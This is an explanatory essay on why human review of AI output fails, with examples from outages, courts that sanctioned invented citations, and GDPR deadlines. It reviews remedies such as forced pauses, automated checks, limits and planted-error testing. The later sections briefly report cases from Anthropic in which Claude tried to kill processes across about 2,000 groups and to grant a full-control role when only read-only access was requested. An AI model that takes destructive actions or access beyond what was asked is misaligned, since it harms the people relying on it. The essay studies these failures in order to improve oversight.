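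According to Microsoft, the three conditions together were within normal limits and would have been harmless without the defect. Even a careful reviewer would therefore have had no good reason to reject the maintenance plan. Finding the defect would have required testing that configuration under heavy load.

The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide for more than four hours. Its contractor L3Harris had been replacing copper lines with fibre and installing a new router at a radio facility in Arkansas. Roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilised the network, and the trouble spread to 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, while the manufacturer said its device had worked as the installer configured it (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead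 of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). On 1 December, the head of the FAA testified that bad installation and configuration were to blame (Giaritelli, 2026, *FAA reveals how botched router upgrade cascaded into nationwide ground stop*).

The right check depends on whose account of the cause is correct. A second technician might have spotted a wrong setting by comparing the router with the installation plan. But if the two types of router couldn't work together, the plan itself was wrong, and the technician would have approved the installation because it matched the plan. Either way, work at one remote site should not have been able to disrupt most of the country's control centres. According to Roda, a design weakness made the disruption worse, because the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network.

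According to the public accounts, planned, routine work caused a failure that the existing safeguards didn't contain. The accounts don't describe how either change was reviewed, so they don't establish whether a reviewer missed something. Timing alone is also a poor basis for guessing at causes. The FAA had expanded an AI system for planning air traffic across the country only three days before the ground stop, but officials did not link the system to the outage.

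### When "user error" hides the workarounds

In both of its replies, Amazon attributed the incident to user error. *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) explains why companies so often reach this conclusion. It adapts a six-step pattern that the researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker found in earlier technologies. A new tool gives people new abilities, which raise what others expect of them. The tool also brings complications, and its users improvise workarounds. Eventually, a situation comes up that the workarounds can't handle. Because the workarounds had hidden the complications, the system had seemed to run smoothly, so people looking back at the failure see only a person who made a mistake.

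One of Allspaw's examples is an AI tool for on-call engineers. It suggests diagnoses that are wrong in ways that are hard to notice, and it writes confident instructions in the style of a runbook (a company's written procedure for handling a problem) without information about the system's current state. Experienced engineers learn to use it for summaries and cross-check the rest. Newer engineers, who have always had the tool, start with its answer and never build the knowledge they would need to check it. When a wrong fix makes an incident worse, the official conclusion is that the engineer should have verified it before acting.

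The wiki case could fit this pattern. Suppose the tool gave advice based on outdated pages 50 times in a year, and engineers recognised it 49 times because they knew which pages to distrust. The company's records would include one incident and one engineer's mistake, but not the 49 times when the engineers' knowledge was the safeguard. If some of those engineers then left, failures would rise even though the tool had not changed. Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units handling more urgent incidents each day, but Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more outages.

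Allspaw made up his examples to see whether the pattern could plausibly apply to generative AI, so they aren't evidence that it does. The pattern is also hard to test, because a team with hidden workarounds and a team with no problems look the same from outside. A company could find out which kind of team it has by asking its engineers to note each time they corrected the tool's advice before acting on it.

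The pattern does not excuse an engineer who skipped an easy check during a quiet shift. Allspaw criticizes companies that buy a tool to resolve incidents faster, reward engineers for speed, and never count checking the tool's output as work. He calls the checking that engineers did anyway "an unfunded mandate".

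## Legal questions and legal filings

People who deal with a breach often have to answer legal questions, and few of them are lawyers. If they ask a language model, a wrong answer can lead the company to misjudge its legal position and, for example, miss a deadline. Anyone who sends or files the model's text without checking it is also responsible for its mistakes. Misjudgements mostly stay inside the company, so there is little evidence about how common they are, but unchecked court filings have left a public record because judges write decisions about them.

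### A wrong start for a 72-hour deadline

This example is constructed. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an analyst at an online marketplace in the EU confirms that an attacker has copied customer records. The security manager running the response asks a model when the company has to notify the data protection regulator. The model's answer is that Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the company 72 hours from the time it finishes assessing the impact of the breach. The team finishes its assessment at noon on Thursday, so the manager plans to notify the regulator by noon on Sunday. But the 72 hours started when the company became aware of the breach, so the deadline was 9 a.m. on Thursday.

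Article 33 of the GDPR requires a company to notify the regulator of a breach promptly and, if it can, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. A company that takes longer must give reasons. A company needn't notify the regulator if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. According to Thomas Helbing's *Notification to the Supervisory Authority (Article 33 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, a company is aware once it is sufficiently certain that the breach affects personal data, and the 72 hours are an outer limit. The marketplace was certain on Monday morning. It didn't need to wait until it had all the details, because Article 33 lets a company send information in stages.

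The model got the regulation, the article and the number of hours right, and a manager who vaguely remembers "72 hours" will take that as confirmation. Even reading Article 33 might not expose the error, because the word "aware" doesn't obviously rule out the model's interpretation and is explained in separate guidance.

The wrong starting point also resembles the right one under another law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident after they decide that it is material, meaning that it matters to investors. The table also includes NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important sectors, on the assumption that all three rules apply to the marketplace.

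| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Deadline in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| NIS2, as adopted in 2022 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Tuesday, 9 a.m., then Thursday, 9 a.m. |
| SEC rule, as adopted in 2023 | Deciding that the incident is material | Four business days | Wednesday of the next week, if the company decides on Thursday |

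The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR deadline for reporting breaches as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Conventus Law explains that companies would have 96 hours and would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. They would send GDPR and NIS2 reports through a single portal. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the European Parliament was still discussing the proposal in summer 2026. The limit is 72 hours until the proposal becomes law. A model that gave the manager the 96-hour figure could cite a real law-firm article, but the deadline would be wrong by a day.

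The manager could have called a lawyer on Monday. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model's answer is wrong, the call would reveal nine in ten such errors, and a late notice would cost the company €200,000 on average. By the cost-benefit rule for checking, the call is worth

0.05 × 0.9 × €200,000 = €9,000.

The lawyer's fee would be a small fraction of that. But if the manager spends an hour away from the response while the attacker is still in the system, the delay could easily cost more than €9,000. The manager may then be right to skip the call, and the company may have been wrong to make the manager responsible for it.

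A wrong answer can also change how urgent the check seems. Because the model gave Sunday as the deadline, the manager could reasonably leave the legal question until the systems were safe. By Thursday afternoon, a lawyer could only confirm that the notice was late. If the model had given a 24-hour deadline, the manager would have sent an incomplete notice earlier than necessary and added to it later, which does little harm. The more harmful error thus also gives the manager a reason to put off checking. This argument is based on incentives, since none of the experiments described so far tested people on legal deadlines.

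### What courts expect of the person who signs

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made invented legal citations notorious. A passenger sued the airline, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases showing that the airline's bankruptcy had extended the time limit for suing, and ChatGPT made some up. Schwartz couldn't practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. Judge Castel recorded that LoDuca reviewed it for style and quoted him as saying, "I was basically looking for a flow." LoDuca read none of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, with whom he had worked for more than 25 years.

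LoDuca did check, but for a quality that language-model output almost always has. Schwartz came closer to finding the problem when he searched for one of the cases, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. He told the court he had thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, because it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could invent a case. Castel didn't fully believe this, since by then the airline's lawyers had said they couldn't find the cases either.

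Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. But under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis. LoDuca had made no inquiry, and he knew that this area of law was new to Schwartz. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000. He added that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when the airline first raised it.

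The English High Court went further two years later in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), a ruling on two separate cases. The court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the government's database of legislation or the National Archives' collection of judgments. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as it would if they relied on a trainee's work or an internet search.

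In the first case, a trainee barrister representing a man who needed housing cited five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI. The law centre that had hired her didn't check barristers' citations, because it hadn't occurred to the staff that a barrister would cite fake cases. In the second, a solicitor in an £89.4 million claim relied on research by his client, who had used AI tools. Of the 45 citations before the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist, including one supposedly decided by the judge dealing with the application. According to the solicitor's lawyer, a barrister had also seen the documents and advised against the application, but hadn't pointed out that the citations were fake.

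In both cases more than one person could have caught the error, but each seems to have been looking at something else or trusting someone else. The court referred the trainee barrister and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators. It cleared a paralegal at the law centre, who had passed every question to her supervisor and followed his instructions.

Other courts have also refused to let lawyers shift responsibility for errors to others. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, mentions a Canadian appeal court's ruling that a lawyer "bears ultimate responsibility" for false citations in a contractor's draft. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware ruling on three lawyers, one of whom said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.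 The judge still found that all three had broken professional conduct rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. Time pressure or candour may have spared the third lawyer the penalty.

This strictness exists because a court can't look up every case in every filing and relies on the signature instead. If the signer could blame a colleague, and the colleague could blame a tool, the signature would give the court no assurance.

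These rules bind lawyers and litigants, not a security manager writing to a regulator. But the GDPR makes the company that controls the data responsible for reporting a breach, and Article 33 has no exception for companies that relied on bad advice.

### A large firm with the right policies

Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, already had rules like those Sharp called for. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules on AI, and its office manual told them to "trust nothing and verify everything". On 9 April 2026, the firm filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case that included false AI-generated citations. In a letter of apology quoted in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us’* (2026), the firm said that staff hadn't followed the AI policy and that its separate citation review had also failed to find the errors. The firm made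 roughly 40 corrections across several documents, some of which fixed ordinary human errors.

An auditor would call the first failure a deficiency in operation, because the policy was sound but people didn't follow it. The second is harder to classify. If the reviewers were told to open every case and didn't, it was also a deficiency in operation. If their job was mainly to check the format of citations, the design of the review was at fault, because a model can format an invented citation perfectly.

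Opposing lawyers pointed out the errors in this case, as they had in *Mata* and in the housing case. They are paid to find weaknesses in court filings, but an internal memo on breach deadlines has no such reader, so a false citation in one could go unnoticed for years.

Policies on AI tools also don't help when people don't realise they are using one. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior English prosecutor had cited an invented case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search. A security manager who types "GDPR breach deadline" into a search engine may also get an AI answer above the links to the regulation.

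### What the number of cases can show

The usual figure for the size of the problem comes from Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false AI-generated material, plus some where AI use was only alleged. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. The legal-data company Vaquill reported that it had 2,184 by 10 October, an average of five new entries a day. Some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin had just found.

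Of the 1,492 US entries, Vaquill counted 885 that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. Only 116 of the 587 had a professional sanction recorded. The number of entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by mid-October.

It isn't an error rate either. Let *N* be the number of filings that lawyers prepare with AI, *e* the share of drafts with a false citation, and *d* the share of those that the signer catches. Let *s* be the share of the remaining errors that somebody notices and a judge writes about. The number of recorded cases is then

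*N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) × *s*.

The database gives only the number of recorded cases, which isn't enough to work out how often false citations reach a court. Suppose it records 200 cases. There could have been 100,000 filings, with false citations in 2% of the drafts. If signers caught 80% of those and courts recorded half of the rest, 0.4% of filings reached a court with a false citation. Or there could have been 20,000 filings, with false citations in 4% of the drafts. If signers caught only half of those and courts again recorded half of the rest, the database would still record 200 cases, but 2% of filings would have reached a court with a false citation.

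A rising count is just as hard to interpret, because more lawyers now use AI and more judges and opponents know to look for its mistakes. The database does show that people still sign filings containing these errors, more than three years after *Mata* made the danger widely known.

It probably also overstates the share of errors that are invented cases, because those are the easiest to prove. Solicitors Journal's *Beyond Ayinde* calls them "merely the most visible failure mode" of legal research with AI.

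### When the source is real

Some legal research tools try to prevent invented citations by searching a database of real cases and statutes, then having a model write an answer based on the results. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports that Magesh and colleagues tested tools of this kind and found that they still gave false answers 17% to 33% of the time. The researchers counted an answer as false if it got the law wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. They published the study in 2025 but tested tools from 2024, so the rates are probably too high for current ones.

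In a 2026 case that Vaquill describes, a lawyer whose brief contained errors admitted using CoCounsel, a research tool from Thomson Reuters, which also runs the legal research service Westlaw. The appeal court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". One case can't show how often such tools fail, but it is a reason to read the source even when the tool comes from a well-known company.

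A model can apply the wrong part of a document even when its search finds the right one. Suppose a company that hosts other firms' data asks when it must report a breach. The tool finds Article 33 of the GDPR and answers "within 72 hours, to the regulator". The article does contain that rule, but it applies to the controller, the organisation that decides how the data are used. The next paragraph covers a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, and requires it to notify the controller without undue delay. The hosting company could spend three days preparing a notice to the regulator when it should be notifying the firms whose data it hosts.

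The court cases include several other kinds of mismatch. Some examples come from the text that ChatGPT invented for *Varghese*, which mixed real cases with made-up ones.

| What is wrong | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | *El Gendi v Camden*, cited in the housing case | Searching for its name |
| The reference number belongs to another case | The number given for *El Gendi* leads to a dispute over a charity's business rates | Opening the case at that number |
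| The case is real but the quotation isn't | *El Al v. Tseng*, quoted in *Varghese* | Searching the case for the quoted words |
| The case is about something else | *In re Rimstat*, cited in *Varghese* on bankruptcy, is about punishing lawyers for misconduct | Reading the case |
| The law is real but misstated | The housing claim said a council must provide accommodation during a review, but the statute says it "may" | Comparing the claim with the statute's wording |

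The checks get slower further down the table. Software can do the first three in seconds, but someone has to understand both the claim and the source to do the last two. A reviewer with ten minutes may confirm that every citation exists and take that as proof that the argument is sound.

Several people caught with invented cases have argued that the citations hardly mattered because the law behind them was right. The trainee barrister's side compared the fake cases to a wrong label on a tin that contains the right product. The court replied that this "entirely misses the point", and the trainee had also misstated the law by changing "may" to "must". Deleting the fake citations doesn't correct that kind of error. Delaware Litigation (2026) describes a corrected brief in which the lawyer had only removed the quotation marks from invented quotations and blamed the oversight on a paralegal's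 review. In an Oregon case that Vaquill summarises, the judge called it a cover-up when lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the claims those cases had supposedly supported.

In *Ayinde*, the High Court also considered whether better prompts would help. A UK tax tribunal had suggested asking the tool to cite specific paragraphs, refuse to answer when unsure, and list the weaknesses of the argument. The court didn't think the last two would materially reduce the risk, and said the critical safeguard is to check the output against an authoritative source. It didn't raise that objection to asking for paragraph numbers, which make the check faster.

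### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The system must also enable them to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls "automation bias", especially when it provides information or recommendations for human decisions.

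These requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and it includes research tools for judges but not for law firms. It also lists safety components of critical infrastructure, though under the Act's introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. Most of the tools described so far therefore fall outside Article 14, including a coding agent and a chatbot that answers a manager's question about the GDPR.

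A 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, narrowed the category further. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system used only for purposes such as user assistance or efficiency, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component. A system still counts if its failure would endanger people's health or safety.

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the AI Omnibus postponed them. The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight under Article 14 among the duties the Commission had proposed to delay. The AI Omnibus and the 96-hour breach deadline come from the same package of proposals, so someone who reads that "the Omnibus" has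 passed could easily conclude that the longer deadline is already law.

When Article 14 takes effect, much will depend on what counts as enabling people to "remain aware", including whether a warning on the screen is enough, as a developer might argue. The medical students in the prescribing experiment had a similar warning and still missed most of the dangerous drugs that the software failed to flag.

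## Ways to make the human check work

Article 14 will require developers to help people stay alert to a model's mistakes, but it doesn't settle how. The options range from changing the reviewer's screen to limiting what an approved mistake can do. The average harm from each output is

*e*(1 − *d*)*H*,

where *e* is again the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* is the catch rate, and *H* is the average harm from a wrong output that gets through. Most of the remedies below aim to raise *d*, but halving *H* does as much good as halving the share of errors that reviewers miss.

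### Answering before seeing the advice

A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may never form an opinion of their own. Designers can counter this by forcing a pause, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three kinds on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI explained each of its suggestions and was right for three-quarters of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, while others first had to answer on their own, click a button, or wait 30 seconds. The three pauses worked about equally well, so the table combines them.

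| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion after a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The pauses reduced overreliance, though people who had them still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. They didn't improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, pauses lowered accuracy by about 5 points on meals the AI got right, which cancelled most of the 19-point gain on the quarter it got wrong. If those effects held for a model that is wrong 2% of the time, pauses would lower overall accuracy by about 4.5 points. They would be worthwhile only if a person's mistake on that 2% did more than about 13 times as much harm as a mistake on the rest.

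People rated the designs with pauses as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The pauses mostly benefited people who enjoy hard thinking. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects professionals in high-stakes fields to be more willing to accept such friction, but says users typically abandon routine tools that demand effort.

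Later results are mixed. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged criminal cases with a fictional AI that was wrong about the last one. Of those who gave their own verdict before seeing the AI's, 66% got that case right, compared with 37% of those who gave it afterwards. The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their verdict. After that, only 43% of them were right, not significantly more than the 34% among people who had seen the AI's assessment first. In a second experiment with 260 people, judging first again made no significant difference to how many went along with a wrong assessment. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forced pause did not reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

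In the criminal cases, many people formed a good judgment and then gave it up. A team could instead record the reviewer's first answer and send any disagreement with the model to someone else, so that the reviewer can't quietly switch. None of these experiments tested that arrangement. An analyst who triages every alert before seeing the model's verdict also saves no time by having the model, so the arrangement suits a few important decisions better than a queue of hundreds.

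### Warnings and training

A warning is meant to correct a reviewer's belief about how often the model is wrong. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked 186 medical students to diagnose three ambiguous cases. They then showed the students an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

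This is a clear null result, but the students gave the advice about half the usual weight even without a warning, which left little for the warning to reduce. Both diagnoses were also plausible in every case, so the experiment couldn't test whether a warning helps people reject advice that is clearly wrong.

Vicente and Matute had more success in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In three experiments with medical tasks, they found that warnings could reduce the influence of an AI's errors. In one, presenting the percentage of wrong recommendations as a risk of error helped. A percentage is more useful to a reviewer than "can make mistakes", which is true of every model and every answer. A team that knows its model misdiagnosed 12% of last quarter's database incidents could display that figure beside each new database diagnosis.

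NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower than those who got error-free suggestions, so the course didn't fully protect them from being misled. The trial doesn't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

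Shorter and more specific instruction may do some good. *Check the box!*, a paper on hiring with AI, describes a flight-simulator study in which people who had learned about automation bias and been urged to verify the system did better than a control group. Long experience helps too. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 46% of mammograms correctly, down from 82%, and inexperienced readers rated 20% correctly, down from 80%. A team can't train a new analyst to the level of the very experienced readers in a week, and even those readers got more than half of these cases wrong.

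### Evidence that takes seconds to check

By the cost-benefit rule, people will check more if checking takes less effort or finds more errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues found evidence of this in five experiments with 731 people. *AI Watchdog* reports that explanations reduced overreliance in these experiments only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, on the idea that people would think harder if they had to fill in the gaps. In the tests, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but according to *AI Watchdog*, the complete solution reduced it more. A reviewer who needs to catch an error is probably better off inspecting a complete solution than filling in the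 gaps in a partial explanation.

The engineer who skipped a $3,000 check during an outage thought it was worth only $500, based on its ability to catch half of the errors. Suppose the tool had shown the memory graph beside its diagnosis of a memory leak, and a glance at the graph cost $50 and caught 30% of errors. By the engineer's own estimate, the glance would be worth $300, so even an overconfident engineer in a hurry should look.

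The most useful evidence to show a reviewer is evidence that would look different if the model were wrong. For a "benign" verdict, the reviewer needs to see the exact search and what it covered, and for advice from a wiki, a current list of the services that would be affected. Software should fetch this evidence directly rather than through the model, because a model can misquote a log as fluently as it can misdiagnose a fault.

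Somebody has to build these lookups for each kind of decision. A reviewer may also be reassured by a source without opening it, as most participants were in the general-knowledge experiment, so it helps to show the relevant line instead of a link.

### A second reviewer

A second person can catch what the first one missed, but how much this helps depends on what the second person looks at. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone.

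Suppose that 40% of a model's mistakes leave no trace in its summary. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't catch those, but catches 80% of the others, for a catch rate of 48%. It is tempting to calculate that two such reviewers would catch

1 − (0.52 × 0.52) = 73%.

But if both reviewers read the same summary, neither can see the hidden 40%. Together they catch 96% of the remaining 60%, which is 58% of the total. The second reviewer raises the total caught by ten percentage points instead of 25.

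To get closer to 73%, the second reviewer needs to start from the logs and reach a verdict before hearing the first reviewer's. Even then, both reviewers may find the same errors hard to spot. A sign-off rule like the one reported at Amazon would work best if the senior engineer knew the system well enough not to need the tool's description of it.

A second reviewer takes more staff time, and each reviewer may check less carefully because the other is there. In the court cases, for example, one lawyer checked the style and trusted a colleague to have checked the law. Giving each reviewer a separate question to answer, and recording both answers, should at least make it clear who checked what.

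### Fewer, larger decisions

A developer might spend 27 minutes on 100 permission prompts. If the developer made five larger decisions instead, the same time would allow more than five minutes for each, which is long enough to read a plan or compare it with the request. Asking for fewer, larger decisions addresses both habituation and the lack of time.

Developers seem to want agents to check in with them during a task. Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 software engineers, of whom 11 preferred an agent to check in at key milestones and two only when something was risky or unexpected. Their paper, *Hedwig*, also cites a 48-person study in which 81% preferred intermediate checkpoints to leaving all confirmation until the end. These preferences don't show that checkpoints help people catch errors, since people also preferred the displays that made them worse at catching errors.

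The reviewer's task at the checkpoint also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people use an AI for writing tasks and review its plans. Some had to identify what the plan assumed, others had to work out what would happen if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the work more demanding. Combining the two exercises seemed no better and possibly worse. Participants, however, found the "what if" question more helpful than looking for assumptions.

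An agent asked to "clean up old branches" assumes this includes branches on the shared server. A developer who has to list the plan's assumptions has a fair chance of noticing this one, but a developer who sees only the delete command may miss it.

Shukla and colleagues built a coding agent, also called Hedwig, that learns when to ask from a developer's past approvals and refusals. In a small test with a simulated cautious developer, it paused for all four changes that a judging model classified as needing approval. Claude Code, with the same preferences written as rules, paused for two. Hedwig also interrupted more often, six times in 11 operations compared with Claude Code's two.

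Learning from approvals is risky if the approvals were careless. In the test, Hedwig's rule was that a developer who had approved at least 90% of past requests wanted fewer check-ins. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, so a tool with this rule would check in less often with a typical user, even one who approves everything without reading.

An agent can also do more damage between two checkpoints than between two prompts. Approving a plan is a meaningful control only if software stops the agent from departing from it.

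### Automated checks

The simplest automated check is a test that runs the program and compares the result with the expected one. Running it takes little effort, fatigue doesn't affect it, and its result depends on what the code does, not on how the code reads. A test covers only the cases its author thought of, so the model that wrote the code should not be the only author of its tests, because the same mistake could appear in both.

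A second model can review things no ordinary test covers, such as a verdict on an alert, but whether the review helps depends heavily on how the team sets it up. After finding that agents made triage worse when they reviewed their own verdicts, Tsegai and colleagues built a new system from the same model. One agent gathers evidence and commits to a verdict. A second challenges the verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides between them or asks for more evidence. The system also requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate one.

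On the same alerts, the new system missed 3.1% of attack alerts, while the best earlier set-up missed 40.4%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, up from about 11%. It took 13 seconds per alert and cost about 11 cents, which is far cheaper than an analyst's time.

This drop in missed attacks must have come mostly from the way the new system investigates, for instance by treating an empty search as a gap to fill, rather than from the separate review. The third agent never recovered an attack that the first agent had dismissed. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the first agent working alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same share as the full system. Analysts would still value the separate review because it cut false alarms from 43 to 12. The third agent overturned the first one's verdict 31 times, and each time it correctly removed a false alarm.

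The system can also fail the way two human reviewers do. In a second set of 337 alerts, it missed one attack. The first agent searched too narrowly and found only the original alert, and the other two agreed with its verdict because they had the same incomplete evidence.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that models, like people, can also rely too much on a tool's output. They asked models to judge whether pieces of C and C++ code were vulnerable, and supplied notes from a program that analyses code automatically. Some notes wrongly listed a missing safety check as present (false assurances), and others wrongly listed an existing check as missing (false alarms). Across 11 model configurations, false assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 points, but false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy.

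The models seem to have looked for errors when a claim raised an alarm, but not when it said something was safe. One of them, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted the two kinds about equally often (79% and 76%), so it could usually spot a false assurance when asked to check.

Telling the model to be careful didn't reliably fix this. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of code, but the gain on new code was only 7 points and not statistically significant. Checking every claim in a separate step and listing the refuted ones worked better, raising accuracy from 54% to 66% in a test Liu and Gao had specified in advance. For another model, the gain was 6 points and could have been due to chance.

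A team that passes one tool's output to another should therefore focus its checks on assurances such as "no related activity" and "input already validated". Deleting these assurances isn't a good solution, because the model missed more vulnerabilities when Liu and Gao removed all of them, including the true ones.

### Limiting the damage

Some mistakes will get past every reviewer, human or automated. Limiting what an agent or engineer can do reduces the harm from these mistakes.

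The strictest limit is a refusal that no ordinary approval can override. Anthropic says the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To send them, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Hedwig lets developers ban actions such as writing to the live settings folder, and the program around the model enforces the ban.

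Two of the incidents that Anthropic says its classifier prevented inside the company show where limits would help. In one, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics chips. A cap on how many things one command can delete would have contained this without any judgment about intent. In the other, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full control of the account. Denying the agent permission to grant such roles would have prevented this.

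Staged release limits how many customers a bad change reaches, and rollback (returning to the previous version) limits how long the change stays live. For the shop that loses $20,000 a minute, noticing and reversing a bad change in five minutes instead of 30 would cut the loss from $600,000 to $100,000. If the change had also reached only 1% of the servers, the loss would be about $1,000. A reviewer would have to catch more than 99% of bad changes to reduce the average loss as much.

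Neither measure helps with a leaked password or a deleted backup. Teams can make some deletions reversible by having the system hide the data for a week before erasing it, but a leak is permanent, so reviewers' time is better spent on actions that could cause a leak. Limits also sometimes block legitimate work, and if getting an exception takes a day, engineers will look for ways around them.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

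A team that adopts any of these remedies needs a way to check whether it worked, such as the one airports use to test baggage screeners. Software at security checkpoints inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Without these tests, a manager could wait years to learn that a screener was missing weapons, because real ones are so rare.

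People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Reviewers of a good model's output are in much the same position, as were the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

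A team can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by occasionally replacing an output with one it knows is wrong and recording whether the reviewer stops it. The software must block the planted output from taking effect if the reviewer approves it, and should reveal the test immediately afterwards. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. Tests of incident diagnoses are safer in drills, because a planted diagnosis during a real outage could prolong it.

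The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants were much better at catching typing errors than errors in applying the rules, so a team that plants only typing errors will overestimate how well its reviewers catch the model's errors. The model's own past mistakes, including omissions, are a good source. The team should also count how often reviewers reject correct answers.

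The number of planted errors determines how precise the estimate is. If reviewers catch a share *d* of *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*) / *n*).

Suppose the team that handles 200 answers a day plants two errors a day. After two working weeks, reviewers have caught 12 of 20, or 60%, but the true catch rate could plausibly be between 39% and 78%, a range too wide to act on. After ten weeks, they have caught 62 of 100, and the plausible range has narrowed to between 52% and 71%. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, it makes four mistakes a day, and at that catch rate reviewers miss between one and two of them. About 100 planted errors is a reasonable minimum for an estimate like this. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take nearly 400.

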